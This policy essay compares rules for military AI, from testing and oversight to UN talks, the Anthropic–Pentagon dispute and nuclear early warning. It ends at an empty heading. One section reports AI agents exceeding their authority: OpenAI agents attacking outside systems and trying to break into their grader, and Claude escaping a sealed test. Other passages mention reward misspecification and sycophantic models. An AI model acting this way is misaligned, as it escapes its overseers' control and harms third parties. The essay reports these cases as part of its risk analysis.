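Until June, the United States required testing, training and oversight for high-impact uses of AI in national security, whether or not they involved weapons. These requirements were in a framework that accompanied President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject. Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance, and gave officials until 3 September to write a new policy for AI in national security systems.

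The Pentagon's targeting doctrine has moved towards delegating more to AI. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on a revision approved in April but never published. The revision envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", so AI would act unless stopped instead of only recommending actions. It acknowledges that this requires unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

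NATO's revised AI strategy, published in July 2024, covers military AI generally, including decision support. It keeps six principles from 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. It also aims to create an alliance-wide network for testing AI. The strategy is a political commitment with no legal force, and it sets no measurable standards for principles such as reliability.

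Britain has gone further towards setting conditions that an inspector could check. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence issued a directive to its own organisations, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The directive covers AI throughout defence, from office software to weapons, and requires a Responsible AI Senior Officer in each major part of the ministry. The ministry can rewrite it without a vote in Parliament, though.

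States that have ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must check the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Lawyers disagree about whether software that only advises a commander counts as one. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

### The United Nations and the weapons convention

In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as voting against it. The resolution covers decision support as well as weapons, but it only set up informal talks in Geneva on opportunities, risks and proposed rules. The Assembly dealt with nuclear command and control in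 a separate text.

The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, discussed the subject again in October 2026. According to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, Pakistan pointed out that armies already use AI to identify targets, while the United States considered the UN the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence". Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a resolution that won 163 votes the same month, but it concerns only autonomous weapons, so it is not a successor to the 2025 text. Supporters of international rules will meet next in Nairobi in April 2027.

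Talks on those weapons have run for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. On 21 November 2026 its review conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years, but did not settle whether it will be binding. Anews reports that a group of government experts will make recommendations on that question and may propose a binding protocol.

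The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. Seven countries had proposed such negotiations before the conference, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. But the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with landmines in the 1990s. That would be faster, but Russia and the United States, whose weapons these states most want to limit, probably wouldn't take part.

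The table compares these rules.

| Rule | Legal force | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binds the Pentagon, which can grant waivers | Mostly not; it covers weapons |
| US memorandum of June 2026 | Binds US agencies; leaves much of the detail to later policies | Yes |
| NATO's revised AI strategy | Political commitment | Yes |
| British directive of 2024 | Binds the Ministry of Defence | Yes |
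| General Assembly resolution of 2025 | Not binding | Yes |
| Planned weapons convention instrument | Undecided | No; only lethal autonomous weapons |

Unless the border ministry is British, no rule in the table would stop it from using an untested warning system. For now, a government that wants binding conditions for decision support has to write its own.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who sets the limits

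Suppliers of AI models also set conditions. According to The Vanguard USA's summary of Anthropic's court petition, the Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy that Anthropic had written for government customers, but in September 2025 it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up all its restrictions except those on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

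The Pentagon would not accept those two. In February 2026 President Trump and Defence Secretary Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and in March the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first measures against Anthropic.

The Pentagon feared that a supplier could design or alter a model to refuse a task the military considered lawful and necessary. Anthropic feared that the military would use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, and it argued in court that the government was punishing it for speaking about AI safety.

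On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic and permanently blocked one of the designations. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic had no secret access to models already installed in national security systems. A few days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed forcing the company to supply its technology, which Lin considered inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

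On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, because Anthropic acknowledges building restrictions into Claude. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant.

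Both rulings can stand. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to rehear the case.

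Neither court decided whether the military should be free to use AI for the two purposes Anthropic refused. The Pentagon has a good argument that an elected government should decide how its armed forces fight, rather than a company, which can also change its restrictions whenever it likes. But "all lawful uses" is only as strict as the law, and the main American rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon itself writes, revises and waives. If the supplier may not set limits and Congress has not done so, the Pentagon is left to limit itself. Human Rights Watch has asked for national legislation on autonomous weapons, which would let elected lawmakers set the limits instead of a company or the Pentagon.

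Trump's memorandum has since given the government more power over AI companies. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system their staff depend on, or materially modify it without approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The wording is narrower than that, and agencies will decide how broadly to apply it.

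The border ministry needs to settle these questions before it depends on a system. Its contract should list the permitted uses and require notice of every change to the model. Its testers should also count refusals as errors, because a model that refuses to assess an attack during a crisis is as useless as one that has crashed.

### A threshold that moves

Regular review can help institutions stay ready as AI systems change quickly. CSIS describes the yearly review of Directive 3000.09, for example, as tying the rule to a "moving technological baseline".

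If a full test takes four months and the supplier releases a new model every three, a ministry that always runs the newest model will never run a tested one. If it keeps each version for a year and tests the next one while the old one is still in use, it will always run a tested model that is between 4 and 16 months old.

Keeping an old model gives a neighbouring state more time to learn how to deceive it, and the supplier may stop maintaining it. Trump's memorandum also puts pressure on agencies to upgrade, since it directs them to make the most advanced models available "without delay". An agency could follow that instruction for translation and office work while keeping a tested version for its crisis team.

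Some of the conditions also need rechecking more often than others. A new model does not affect the minister's power to authorise the role or who is accountable for it, but it may invalidate the test results and the officers' exams. An institution can therefore become ready, but only for a particular role, model version and setting, and its readiness has to be renewed. CSET's cycle of continuous certification follows the same idea.

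Advocates of early use worry that opponents will use such conditions to block it permanently. CSIS argues that, for autonomous weapons, "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. The worry is justified if critics add a new condition each time the ministry meets the last one. To prevent this, the ministry can publish the pass marks and a decision date before testing starts, and add conditions later only in response to an incident or a change in the system. It should also say in advance how much retesting each kind of change would require. A new image model might require a week of tests on the same 60 exercises, while a new supplier would require repeating the trial.

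## Decide between early use and waiting

Once the border ministry has met its inspector's conditions, it could start using the warning system immediately or wait two years for a better one. Meeting the conditions shows that the ministry can run the system and notice its failures, but not whether the benefits of starting now outweigh the failures it would avoid by waiting.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

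The bluntest official case for early use is a memo that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a system does what the people responsible for it intend. The memo doesn't define the word, and since much of it is about bureaucratic obstacles, Hegseth may partly have meant agreement between offices.

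His orders are clearer. The armed forces must get the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute, and the memo lists testing and certification among possible obstacles. Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war". One of seven leading projects will develop AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

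The main argument behind the memo is that rivals will not wait. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, thinks the department has used too little AI in the past. China moves civilian AI into its armed forces through state-directed projects and contracts. The United States can't direct its economy that way, so it would have to learn faster and replace failed systems sooner. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) presents this as a plausible way to get ahead, but one with risks in carrying it out.

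This argument is strong where two sides' systems compete directly. If the neighbour's staff can plan an air strike in a minute and the ministry's staff need an hour to move their aircraft, the ministry may lose the aircraft on the ground. The argument is weaker for warning and diplomacy. The ministry loses nothing if a neighbour translates documents faster, and a neighbour with a more accurate warning system is less likely to mistake the ministry's exercises for an attack.

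The memo also says that the United States is already ahead. A state that is ahead has more time for testing than one that is behind, unless it would lose its lead within months. Hegseth may believe that the United States would, but he doesn't estimate how long the lead would last or how much harm either kind of risk could do. He also ranks the risks the same way for office assistants and attack planning, although a failure in attack planning does far more harm.

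### Lives lost while waiting

People go on making deadly mistakes while a ministry waits to adopt an AI system. If a warning system would have prevented some of those mistakes, people have died because of the delay, even though nobody will identify the victims. Advocates of early use are right that officials tend to overlook these deaths, because an inquiry follows when a new system fails but not when a ministry postpones buying one.

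The size of this loss is much harder to establish. *AI can predict war. But will we act in time?* reports that Rhombus, a Silicon Valley firm, forecast Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80% certainty. One correct forecast is weak evidence without a count of the firm's false alarms. Some allies also didn't believe correct American and British warnings at the time.

A ministry should therefore use its own trial to estimate what it would lose by waiting. Suppose officers with the system caught one more real attack in every twenty than officers without it. The ministry would lose that benefit by waiting if it would have acted on the extra warnings, and almost nothing if nobody would have acted on them.

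### Learning before a crisis

One can accept that hasty adoption is dangerous and still argue for early use. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argues that if the US federal government adopts AI slowly now, it is more likely to rush later. She works at Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. An agency that starts gradually has time to hire experts, test its systems repeatedly and build some of its own tools. One that holds back will still face pressure to automate, and in a crisis it may skip the testing. By then fewer companies may sell the best models, which would also leave the agency with less bargaining power.

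Suppose the neighbour attacks in 2028 and the minister demands an AI system the next day. A ministry that has used one on quiet borders for two years will know which mistakes the system makes, whereas a ministry that has done nothing will get a system none of its officers understand while the country is under attack. This is perhaps the best argument for starting early, because people who fear untested systems have the most reason to accept it.

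The argument supports gradual use, though, and Vaintrob warns that even steady adoption may make officials less alert to the risks or lead them to want more automation than they can manage. The argument also fits foreign ministries better than armed forces. By her figures, the Pentagon already had 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that adoption has since accelerated but remains concentrated in a few large agencies. A general order to adopt AI faster would therefore probably have the most effect in the agencies that already use it most.

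To learn from use, organisations also have to record what goes wrong. In his memo, Hegseth asks for feedback from operators within days and says that failure should speed up learning. But the measures he names are speed of deployment, cycle time, usage and "mission impact". Only the last might include errors, so an office could do well on the other three while repeating the same mistake.

Agencies can prepare without relying on AI. Vaintrob suggests standby teams of experts and ready-made procedures for adopting systems quickly in an emergency. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *The AI Adoption Gap* replies that agencies would still need time to approve such tools, buy them and train staff, perhaps as much time as developing their own would take. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes building components and a track record now, while waiting for better capabilities. The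 border ministry could let the system assess every exercise for a year and store the results where duty officers can't see them. The officers would gain no practice with it, but the ministry would learn how often the system is wrong without risking anyone acting on its mistakes.

### Protective tools before the dangers

Some AI tools may protect against dangers that other AI creates. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists forecasting, automated negotiation and treaty verification among them. Companies will eventually build most useful tools anyway, so deliberate effort may bring one forward by only a few months. Forethought argues that a few months can still matter a great deal when AI progresses quickly, because a remedy that would have arrived after a danger may then arrive before it.

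For example, the neighbour might learn to fake convincing satellite images in March, while the ministry does not expect to have a tool that detects them until June, leaving it exposed for three months. If extra money brought the detector forward to February, it would be ready before the first fake. The ministry can speed up the detector alone, whereas stopping the neighbour from making fakes would need the neighbour's consent.

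Protective tools can often be used for attack or coercion too. Software that finds hidden missile launchers for a treaty inspector also produces a list of targets. A good forecast of a neighbour's reaction can help a government avoid a war or choose the best moment to start one. Forethought itself warns that tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort others with credible threats.

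A protective tool that doesn't work may also do harm. A detector that wrongly labels genuine images as fake could lead the crisis team to ignore a real attack. Forethought's argument is therefore a good reason to fund and test protective tools early, but not to shorten the tests.

### Mistakes that are hard to reverse

Advocates of waiting point out that a ministry that waits too long can still start next year, but the harm from starting too early may be irreversible. For example, a false alarm from the software can lead to mobilisation and start a war.

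A missed attack can't be undone either. The people whom Hamas killed on 7 October 2023 died after officers had rejected an analyst's warning. Irreversible harm is a reason to weigh severe errors heavily, whether a person or a system makes them. It favours waiting only if using the system would lead to more severe errors than people already make. A separate reason to wait is that a ministry is freer to change its mind before it has changed how it works.

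Using AI gradually reduces this freedom. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The AI Adoption Gap* criticised Vaintrob for saying too little about governments' growing dependence on AI. A commenter on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, who has experience of scenario planning, describes how this dependence could develop. Planning exercises are often valuable mainly because they make the right people think together about the future, and officials lose that practice if software does the thinking.

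Governments that replace officers with AI could also lose people who would refuse orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that several South Korean commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024, which probably prevented something worse. Software doing such officers' work might comply. A ministry can retrain analysts within a couple of years, but rebuilding a corps of officers willing to refuse orders would take much longer.

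Waiting doesn't guarantee independence, however. Vaintrob argues that a government without experienced staff can't judge or replace what suppliers sell it, so a late buyer may end up more dependent than an early one. Regular drills without the system would help both early and late buyers.

Another risk is that allies who share a model will all miss the same attack. Suppose five allied ministries each run a separate warning system with a 2% chance of missing a particular attack. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one ministry misses it is about 10%, but the chance that all five do is about three in a billion. If all five use the same model, both chances are 2%, because the ministries either all detect the attack or all miss it. The allies would also lose useful disagreement like that of early 2022, when the American services could have corrected the French ones.

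People share errors too, as the Israeli analysts did in 1973. Buying from different suppliers might help, but perhaps less than ministries hope. All eight language models that Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds tested gave advice slanted in the same direction. Allies that wait could at least find out whether their systems fail on the same cases.

### Amodei's essay and the agents that exceeded their authority

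The best-known recent argument for slowing down is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September by Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One of his reasons is that AI has helped to build its own successors much faster since the summer.

The other is a series of incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions. During a test in the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the company Hugging Face. They also tried to break into the software that graded their performance. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* adds that Anthropic's Claude escaped from a supposedly sealed test and reached the systems of three real companies, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has documented further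 unauthorised actions by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

Amodei accepts that the OpenAI incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that is more capable but no better aligned could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this forecast. But the incidents show that agents can pursue a goal by means their developers never authorised. Hegseth had decided to accept "imperfect alignment" months before the incidents.

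They matter most for agents that can take actions on a network. A warning system that can only display an assessment can't attack anything, but its goals can still differ from its users'. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* gives the example of a targeting system whose training accidentally rewards the wrong thing, so it favours unimportant targets that are easy to confirm over important ones that are hard to confirm. Such a system would never break a rule, and its users might not notice the problem for months.

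Calls to pause AI development began in 2023. Amodei rejects them because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He would ask anyone proposing a delay, "*what would you do with the extra time*?" He thinks an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research. A ministry that wants to wait should have to answer the same question. Testing the system on 60 more exercises is a good answer, but waiting for the technology to mature is a poor one unless someone else is working to improve it.

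The Anthropic CEO's proposal concerns how fast companies build models, but a ministry decides only when to use them. Elon Musk made a similar distinction in response, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thought research was unlikely to slow but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A ministry can wait to use new models even if every company speeds up. If companies did slow down, a ministry might sensibly start sooner, because its testers could finish with one model before the next replaced it.

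Among those who want more time, Amodei is a moderate. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable and proposes legal speed limits instead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen want much more time. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen says superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should arrive over many years, "maybe a decade or so", rather than one year. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since his company is preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* notes that some readers dismissed Amodei's September essay as marketing.

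### A break-even model

Suppose, with invented numbers, that using AI in a role brings one more unit of benefit a year than people working without it, and that a severe failure causes a loss of 200 units. In the first year, the system adds 2 percentage points to the chance of such a failure, and this extra chance halves every year as systems and tests improve. The expected loss is the extra chance multiplied by 200 units.

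| Year of use | Extra chance of a severe failure | Expected loss | Benefit minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2% | 4 | −3 |
| In one year | 1% | 2 | −1 |
| In two years | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| In three years | 0.25% | 0.5 | +0.5 |

Use breaks even after two years. With yearly benefit *B*, failure cost *C* and an extra chance that starts at *p* and halves every year, the wait in years is

log₂(*pC*/*B*),

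or zero if *pC* is no larger than *B*.

The ministry can shorten the wait by narrowing the role. If the system may show its assessment but not draft a call-up order, a severe failure might cause a loss of 50 units instead of 200. The expected loss then starts at 1 unit, so use breaks even now. Narrowing may also reduce the benefit. If the benefit fell to half a unit a year, the ministry would still have to wait one year.

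If the extra chance is really 8%, the expected loss falls from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and then 1, so the wait is four years. Each doubling of the estimate adds a year. By the rule of three, it would take about 150 years of use without a severe failure to show that the chance was below 2%, so testers have to infer it from smaller errors and near misses. Two competent teams' estimates could easily differ by a factor of four.

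That matters less than it seems, because the ministry would lose different amounts by starting too early and too late. If it starts now when it should have waited two years, it loses 4 units in expectation (3 in the first year and 1 in the second). If it starts two years too late, it loses only half a unit, because the role would have brought little net benefit at first. It would have to start about six years too late to lose 4 units. In this example, a ministry that is unsure should wait a little longer, but it can't keep putting off the start every year.

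The most questionable assumption is that the chance of failure halves each year. AI forecasting improved greatly within about a year, which supports the idea that a short delay can be valuable. But a model may become more capable without becoming safer in a particular role. Amodei's fear about agents implies that failures will become more damaging. If the damage doubles each year while the chance of failure halves, the expected loss stays at 4, and the role never breaks even. The ministry would then have to limit what the system can do instead of waiting for a better one.

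The extra chance may also fall only through use, because officers have to see the system's mistakes before they can learn to catch them. In that case waiting gains nothing, since the expected loss will still be 4 whenever the ministry starts. The ministry should start where mistakes do little harm. On a quiet border, where a severe failure would mean a loss of 10 units, the expected loss in the first year is only 0.2. If the lessons carry over and the chance halves with each year of use, the ministry could start on the dangerous border after two years. The lessons may not carry over fully, because officers on a quiet border rarely face a deadline.

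The table also counts the risk every year, but most of it may come only once, during the changeover, while officers are learning and the old system is being taken apart. In that case, the ministry should wait another year only if this reduces the one-off loss by more than the year's lost benefit. If the loss starts at 4 units and halves every year, the first year of waiting saves 2 units and the second saves 1, so the ministry should wait one or two years. If the loss falls by 90% a year, one year is enough. If it falls by only 10% a year, the first year saves just 0.4 units, so the ministry should start at once, provided it will use the system for more than four years.

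Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also finds that very fast and very slow progress in safety both favour an earlier launch, while progress at rates in between favours the longest waits. He warns that a badly run pause can do more harm than good. But he is writing about launching superintelligence, which he compares to risky surgery for a fatal illness, so his willingness to accept very high risks does not carry over to a warning desk. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, criticises him for considering only people alive today.

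### The race between two states

The break-even model leaves out how the neighbour may react to what the ministry does. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) describes how faster military decisions push adversaries to develop similar systems, which leaves both sides less time for human judgement. Each government then justifies its own haste by pointing to the other's. Rivals may indeed refuse to wait, partly because they expect that we won't wait either.

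Suppose each government can test its systems first or rush them into use. In each cell of the table, the first number is the value to the ministry's government and the second is the value to the neighbour's. Higher is better, and the numbers are again invented.

| | Neighbour tests first | Neighbour rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ministry tests first** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ministry rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

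The ministry and its neighbour face a prisoner's dilemma. The ministry gains one unit by rushing, whether the neighbour tests first (4 instead of 3) or also rushes (1 instead of 0). The neighbour faces the same choice, so both rush and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they tested first.

A promise to test first doesn't change the result, because if the ministry trusts the neighbour to keep the promise, it still does best by breaking its own. Even imperfect verification can change the result. Suppose that with probability *q* the neighbour discovers the cheating in time and rushes too, so that both get 1. The ministry can then expect 4 − 3*q* from cheating and 3 from keeping the agreement, so it does better by keeping the agreement once *q* exceeds one third.

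The table's payoff for rushing alone may also be too high. If an untested system fails often enough, a state that rushes alone might get 2 instead of 4. Each state then does best by testing first if its neighbour does too, and the only reason to rush is fear that the neighbour will. With these numbers, the ministry should test first if it thinks the neighbour is at least 50% likely to do so. An honest exchange of plans might be enough to reassure both sides, without inspectors. Leaders who overestimate the benefits of speed may therefore race when neither side has anything to gain.

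Verification is difficult because inspectors can count missile silos but can't tell from outside whether military planners used AI to write a plan. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees, and calls this the key step towards verifying any agreement. Few armies would offer a rival's inspectors that access. Forethought imagines AI inspectors that both sides trust not to leak secrets. They might solve the problem, but the two states would first have to agree on who builds them.

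Governments could more easily check each other's conduct, such as whether the other side announces its exercises in advance and answers the telephone. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes an American agreement with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help a government explain a false alarm before the other side responded, though it wouldn't expose a state that rushed. If the hotline reduced the harm of a severe failure from 200 units to 100, the wait in the break-even model would fall from two years to one.

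An agreement also has to leave both states better off than racing does. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States, and supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips. According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI, while President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China has little reason to accept an agreement that would keep it permanently behind the United States.

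The ministry can reduce the temptation to rush by making its own tests faster, which doesn't require anyone else's agreement. If a full test takes four months, a state that skips it gains a four-month advantage. If the ministry keeps its past exercises ready to run and its testers on call, the same test might take two weeks, and skipping it would gain very little. Forethought's policy paper likewise favours safeguards that don't seriously slow a government down, since a democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

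## Decide what AI may do around nuclear weapons

The break-even model is little help with nuclear weapons. A software failure could kill millions of people, but so could a human mistake that better software would have prevented, and nobody can estimate the probability of either well enough to compare them. A government therefore has to consider each step between the first sensor reading and the launch separately, because AI may be useful at one step and unacceptable at the next.

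### From sensor to launch order

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. The table gives rounded times for the steps American officials would have to complete in that period if the president wanted to launch US land-based missiles before the attack destroyed them. The real procedures are secret, and published estimates differ by several minutes.

| Step | Minutes |
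|---|---|
| Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors | 1 |
| Warning crews check the data and judge whether this is an attack | 3 |
| Officers reach the president and describe the attack and the options | 6 |
| The president decides | 10 |
| The Pentagon confirms the president's identity and sends the order; launch crews check the codes and fire | 5 |
| The missiles get clear of their silos before the first warheads arrive | 5 |

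Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had only six minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of nuclear attack. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 12 minutes. The other steps in a response already take 20 minutes, so the president would have no time to decide.

The deadline applies only to weapons that the attack could destroy. American submarines at sea would probably survive and could retaliate the next day. A president can therefore wait, at the risk of losing the land-based missiles. Launching them on a false alarm would be worse than losing them, because nobody can recall a missile in flight.

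### Sorting the sensor data

The case for AI is strongest at the first step, detecting a launch. Satellites that look for the heat of rockets also pick up forest fires, gas flares and reflected sunlight. Engineers have records of thousands of missile tests and space launches, so they can train a model to tell rockets from these other sources and can measure how often it is wrong. Such a model might have recognised the sunlit clouds that caused the Soviet false alarm in 1983.

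Sorting the data faster would also give the president a little more time. If software made the crews' three minutes of checking unnecessary, the president would have 13 minutes instead of 10, but still none against the submarine missile. Software would help more by spotting preparations hours before a launch, or by showing that apparent preparations are harmless. In a recent crisis between India and Pakistan, analysts reportedly used software to clarify what was happening at Pakistani bases, which made it less likely that anyone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations.

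An enemy could try to corrupt the data. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that many experts, including former military officers, fear such "poisoning" could lead to a hasty or misguided launch. A filter can also hide a real attack if that type of missile was not in its training data. Both dangers are smaller if the AI only adds a label to the data and the crews can still see everything it rejected.

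### Judging whether it is an attack

Detecting a rocket is much easier than knowing that a nuclear attack has begun. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that crews examine 100 doubtful events a year and that a real attack would come once in a thousand years. A system that wrongly reported an attack in one of every 10,000 harmless events would raise about one false alarm a century, or about ten for every real attack. An alarm is more likely to be real in a serious crisis, when an attack is more likely, but leaders are then also more willing to believe a false one.

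No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another, so an AI model has no real examples to learn from. Engineers can simulate attacks, but a simulation contains only what its designers expect, and a real attacker would try to do something else. False alarms are nearly as hard to learn from. A test program, a faulty circuit, sunlight and a scientific rocket have each caused one, and a model trained on these four might not recognise a false alarm with a different cause.

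The same lack of data means nobody can check whether such a system is well calibrated. A leader might still find a figure such as 74% more convincing than an analyst who says the evidence is unclear, especially if the software also shows animated missile tracks and a countdown.

An AI system might also misread an adversary's intentions. In June 2025 Iran retaliated for American air strikes by firing missiles at a US base in Qatar. It had planned the attack to avoid casualties, and human analysts read it as a sign of restraint. Software that classified events by weapon type might have recorded it only as an attack on an American base. We don't know whether a modern system would have made this mistake, but a government would need to test for it.

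Two states' systems could also raise each other's estimates of the chance of attack. Suppose one side's software puts that chance at 20%, and its government disperses its bombers. The other side sees this and raises its alert. The first side's software has learned that states raise their alert four times as often when they are about to attack as when they are not, so it multiplies the odds of attack by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, and reports 50%. But the other side was only responding to the bombers and would have done so whatever its plans, so the estimate should have stayed at 20%. The other side's software may be making the same mistake. Human analysts also misread reactions as plans, but they can call the other side and ask what prompted the alert.

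An AI system could still give a useful second opinion. It is probably safest to let it list innocent explanations for an alarm, which the crews can then check, but not to let it raise the official level of alarm. This would limit the harm from its false alarms. It could also lead crews to dismiss a real attack, but the surviving submarines make that error less disastrous.

### Briefing the leader and proposing options

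A language model could condense dozens of reports into a page that the president can read in a minute. It could also suggest responses that aren't on the prepared list, including some that use no nuclear weapons. The political scientists Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue that AI's unemotional analysis could help leaders understand an opponent's point of view and find room for restraint. For example, a model might help a frightened leader by pointing out that the opponent is also afraid.

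The main objection is that there isn't enough time to check the page. If the summary omits that the radars have detected nothing, the president may never learn it. Language models also tend to agree with their users, so a leader who asks for evidence that the attack is real may receive a persuasive list. And models learn from books and articles that cover wars at length but give little space to crises that did not lead to war, so they may treat escalation as more normal than it is.

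These objections are much weaker months before a crisis. Staff could then use a model to suggest responses missing from existing plans, and lawyers and commanders could examine each one. Staff would have to label the model's scenarios carefully as hypothetical, because planners who see a simulated nuclear exchange over Taiwan often enough may start to treat it as a forecast and base alert levels on it.

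During the ten minutes, the briefing should come from a person who has seen the sensor data and can say "we don't know". AI could still help translate messages, such as one from the other side's leader, as long as a human interpreter checks the result.

### Sending the order

Once the president has decided, the order has to reach the launch crews exactly as given, even if explosions have cut some of the communication lines. Software could choose a working route and spot signs of tampering. Engineers can test this by cutting lines in an exercise.

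But the software should never write or alter the order. Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes they already hold, so a message with a wrong digit fails the check. A language model that could rephrase messages would add a new source of error to a system that is valuable because it only copies them. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, the US Congress stated that AI must not undermine the authentication of such messages, or the principle that carrying out the president's nuclear decisions requires positive human action. The provision is labelled a "sense of Congress" in its title, which usually means that it expresses an opinion and is not an enforceable rule.

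### Lowther and McGiffin's automated response

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed going much further in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). Their argument runs as follows:

1. Deterrence works only if an enemy believes that the United States will retaliate.
2. Very fast missiles and cruise missiles that are hard to detect leave the president less time, and perhaps too little to detect an attack, decide and give an order.
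3. An enemy might therefore hope to destroy the American leadership before it could respond.
4. The United States should consider building an AI-based system with responses chosen in advance, which would detect an attack, decide and direct the forces itself.

The case for this is stronger than critics usually admit. A president would choose the responses beforehand, calmly and with advice, which may be better than choosing them in six minutes while frightened. If retaliation were certain, the president would also have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

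Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the idea within weeks. He strongly favoured military AI in general and hesitated only about nuclear command and control.

The proposal responds to a problem that the United States has lived with for decades. During the Cold War, Soviet submarines off the American coast could strike within minutes, so the United States kept its own submarines hidden at sea, where they could retaliate even if Washington were destroyed. Orders still have to reach the submarines, but the government can strengthen communications and plan who takes command if the president dies. Neither step requires letting software decide anything. If an enemy already thinks retaliation is 95% likely, raising that to 99% adds little deterrence.

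The automated system could fail on any day of the year. By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 years of operation without a false launch to show that the yearly chance was below one in 10,000. Simulated tests can't replace those years, because the dangerous faults are the ones nobody thought to simulate. Responses chosen in advance would also fit badly if a submarine crew fired a single missile without authority, or if a third country faked an attack to start a war between two others.

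### The Soviet Perimeter system

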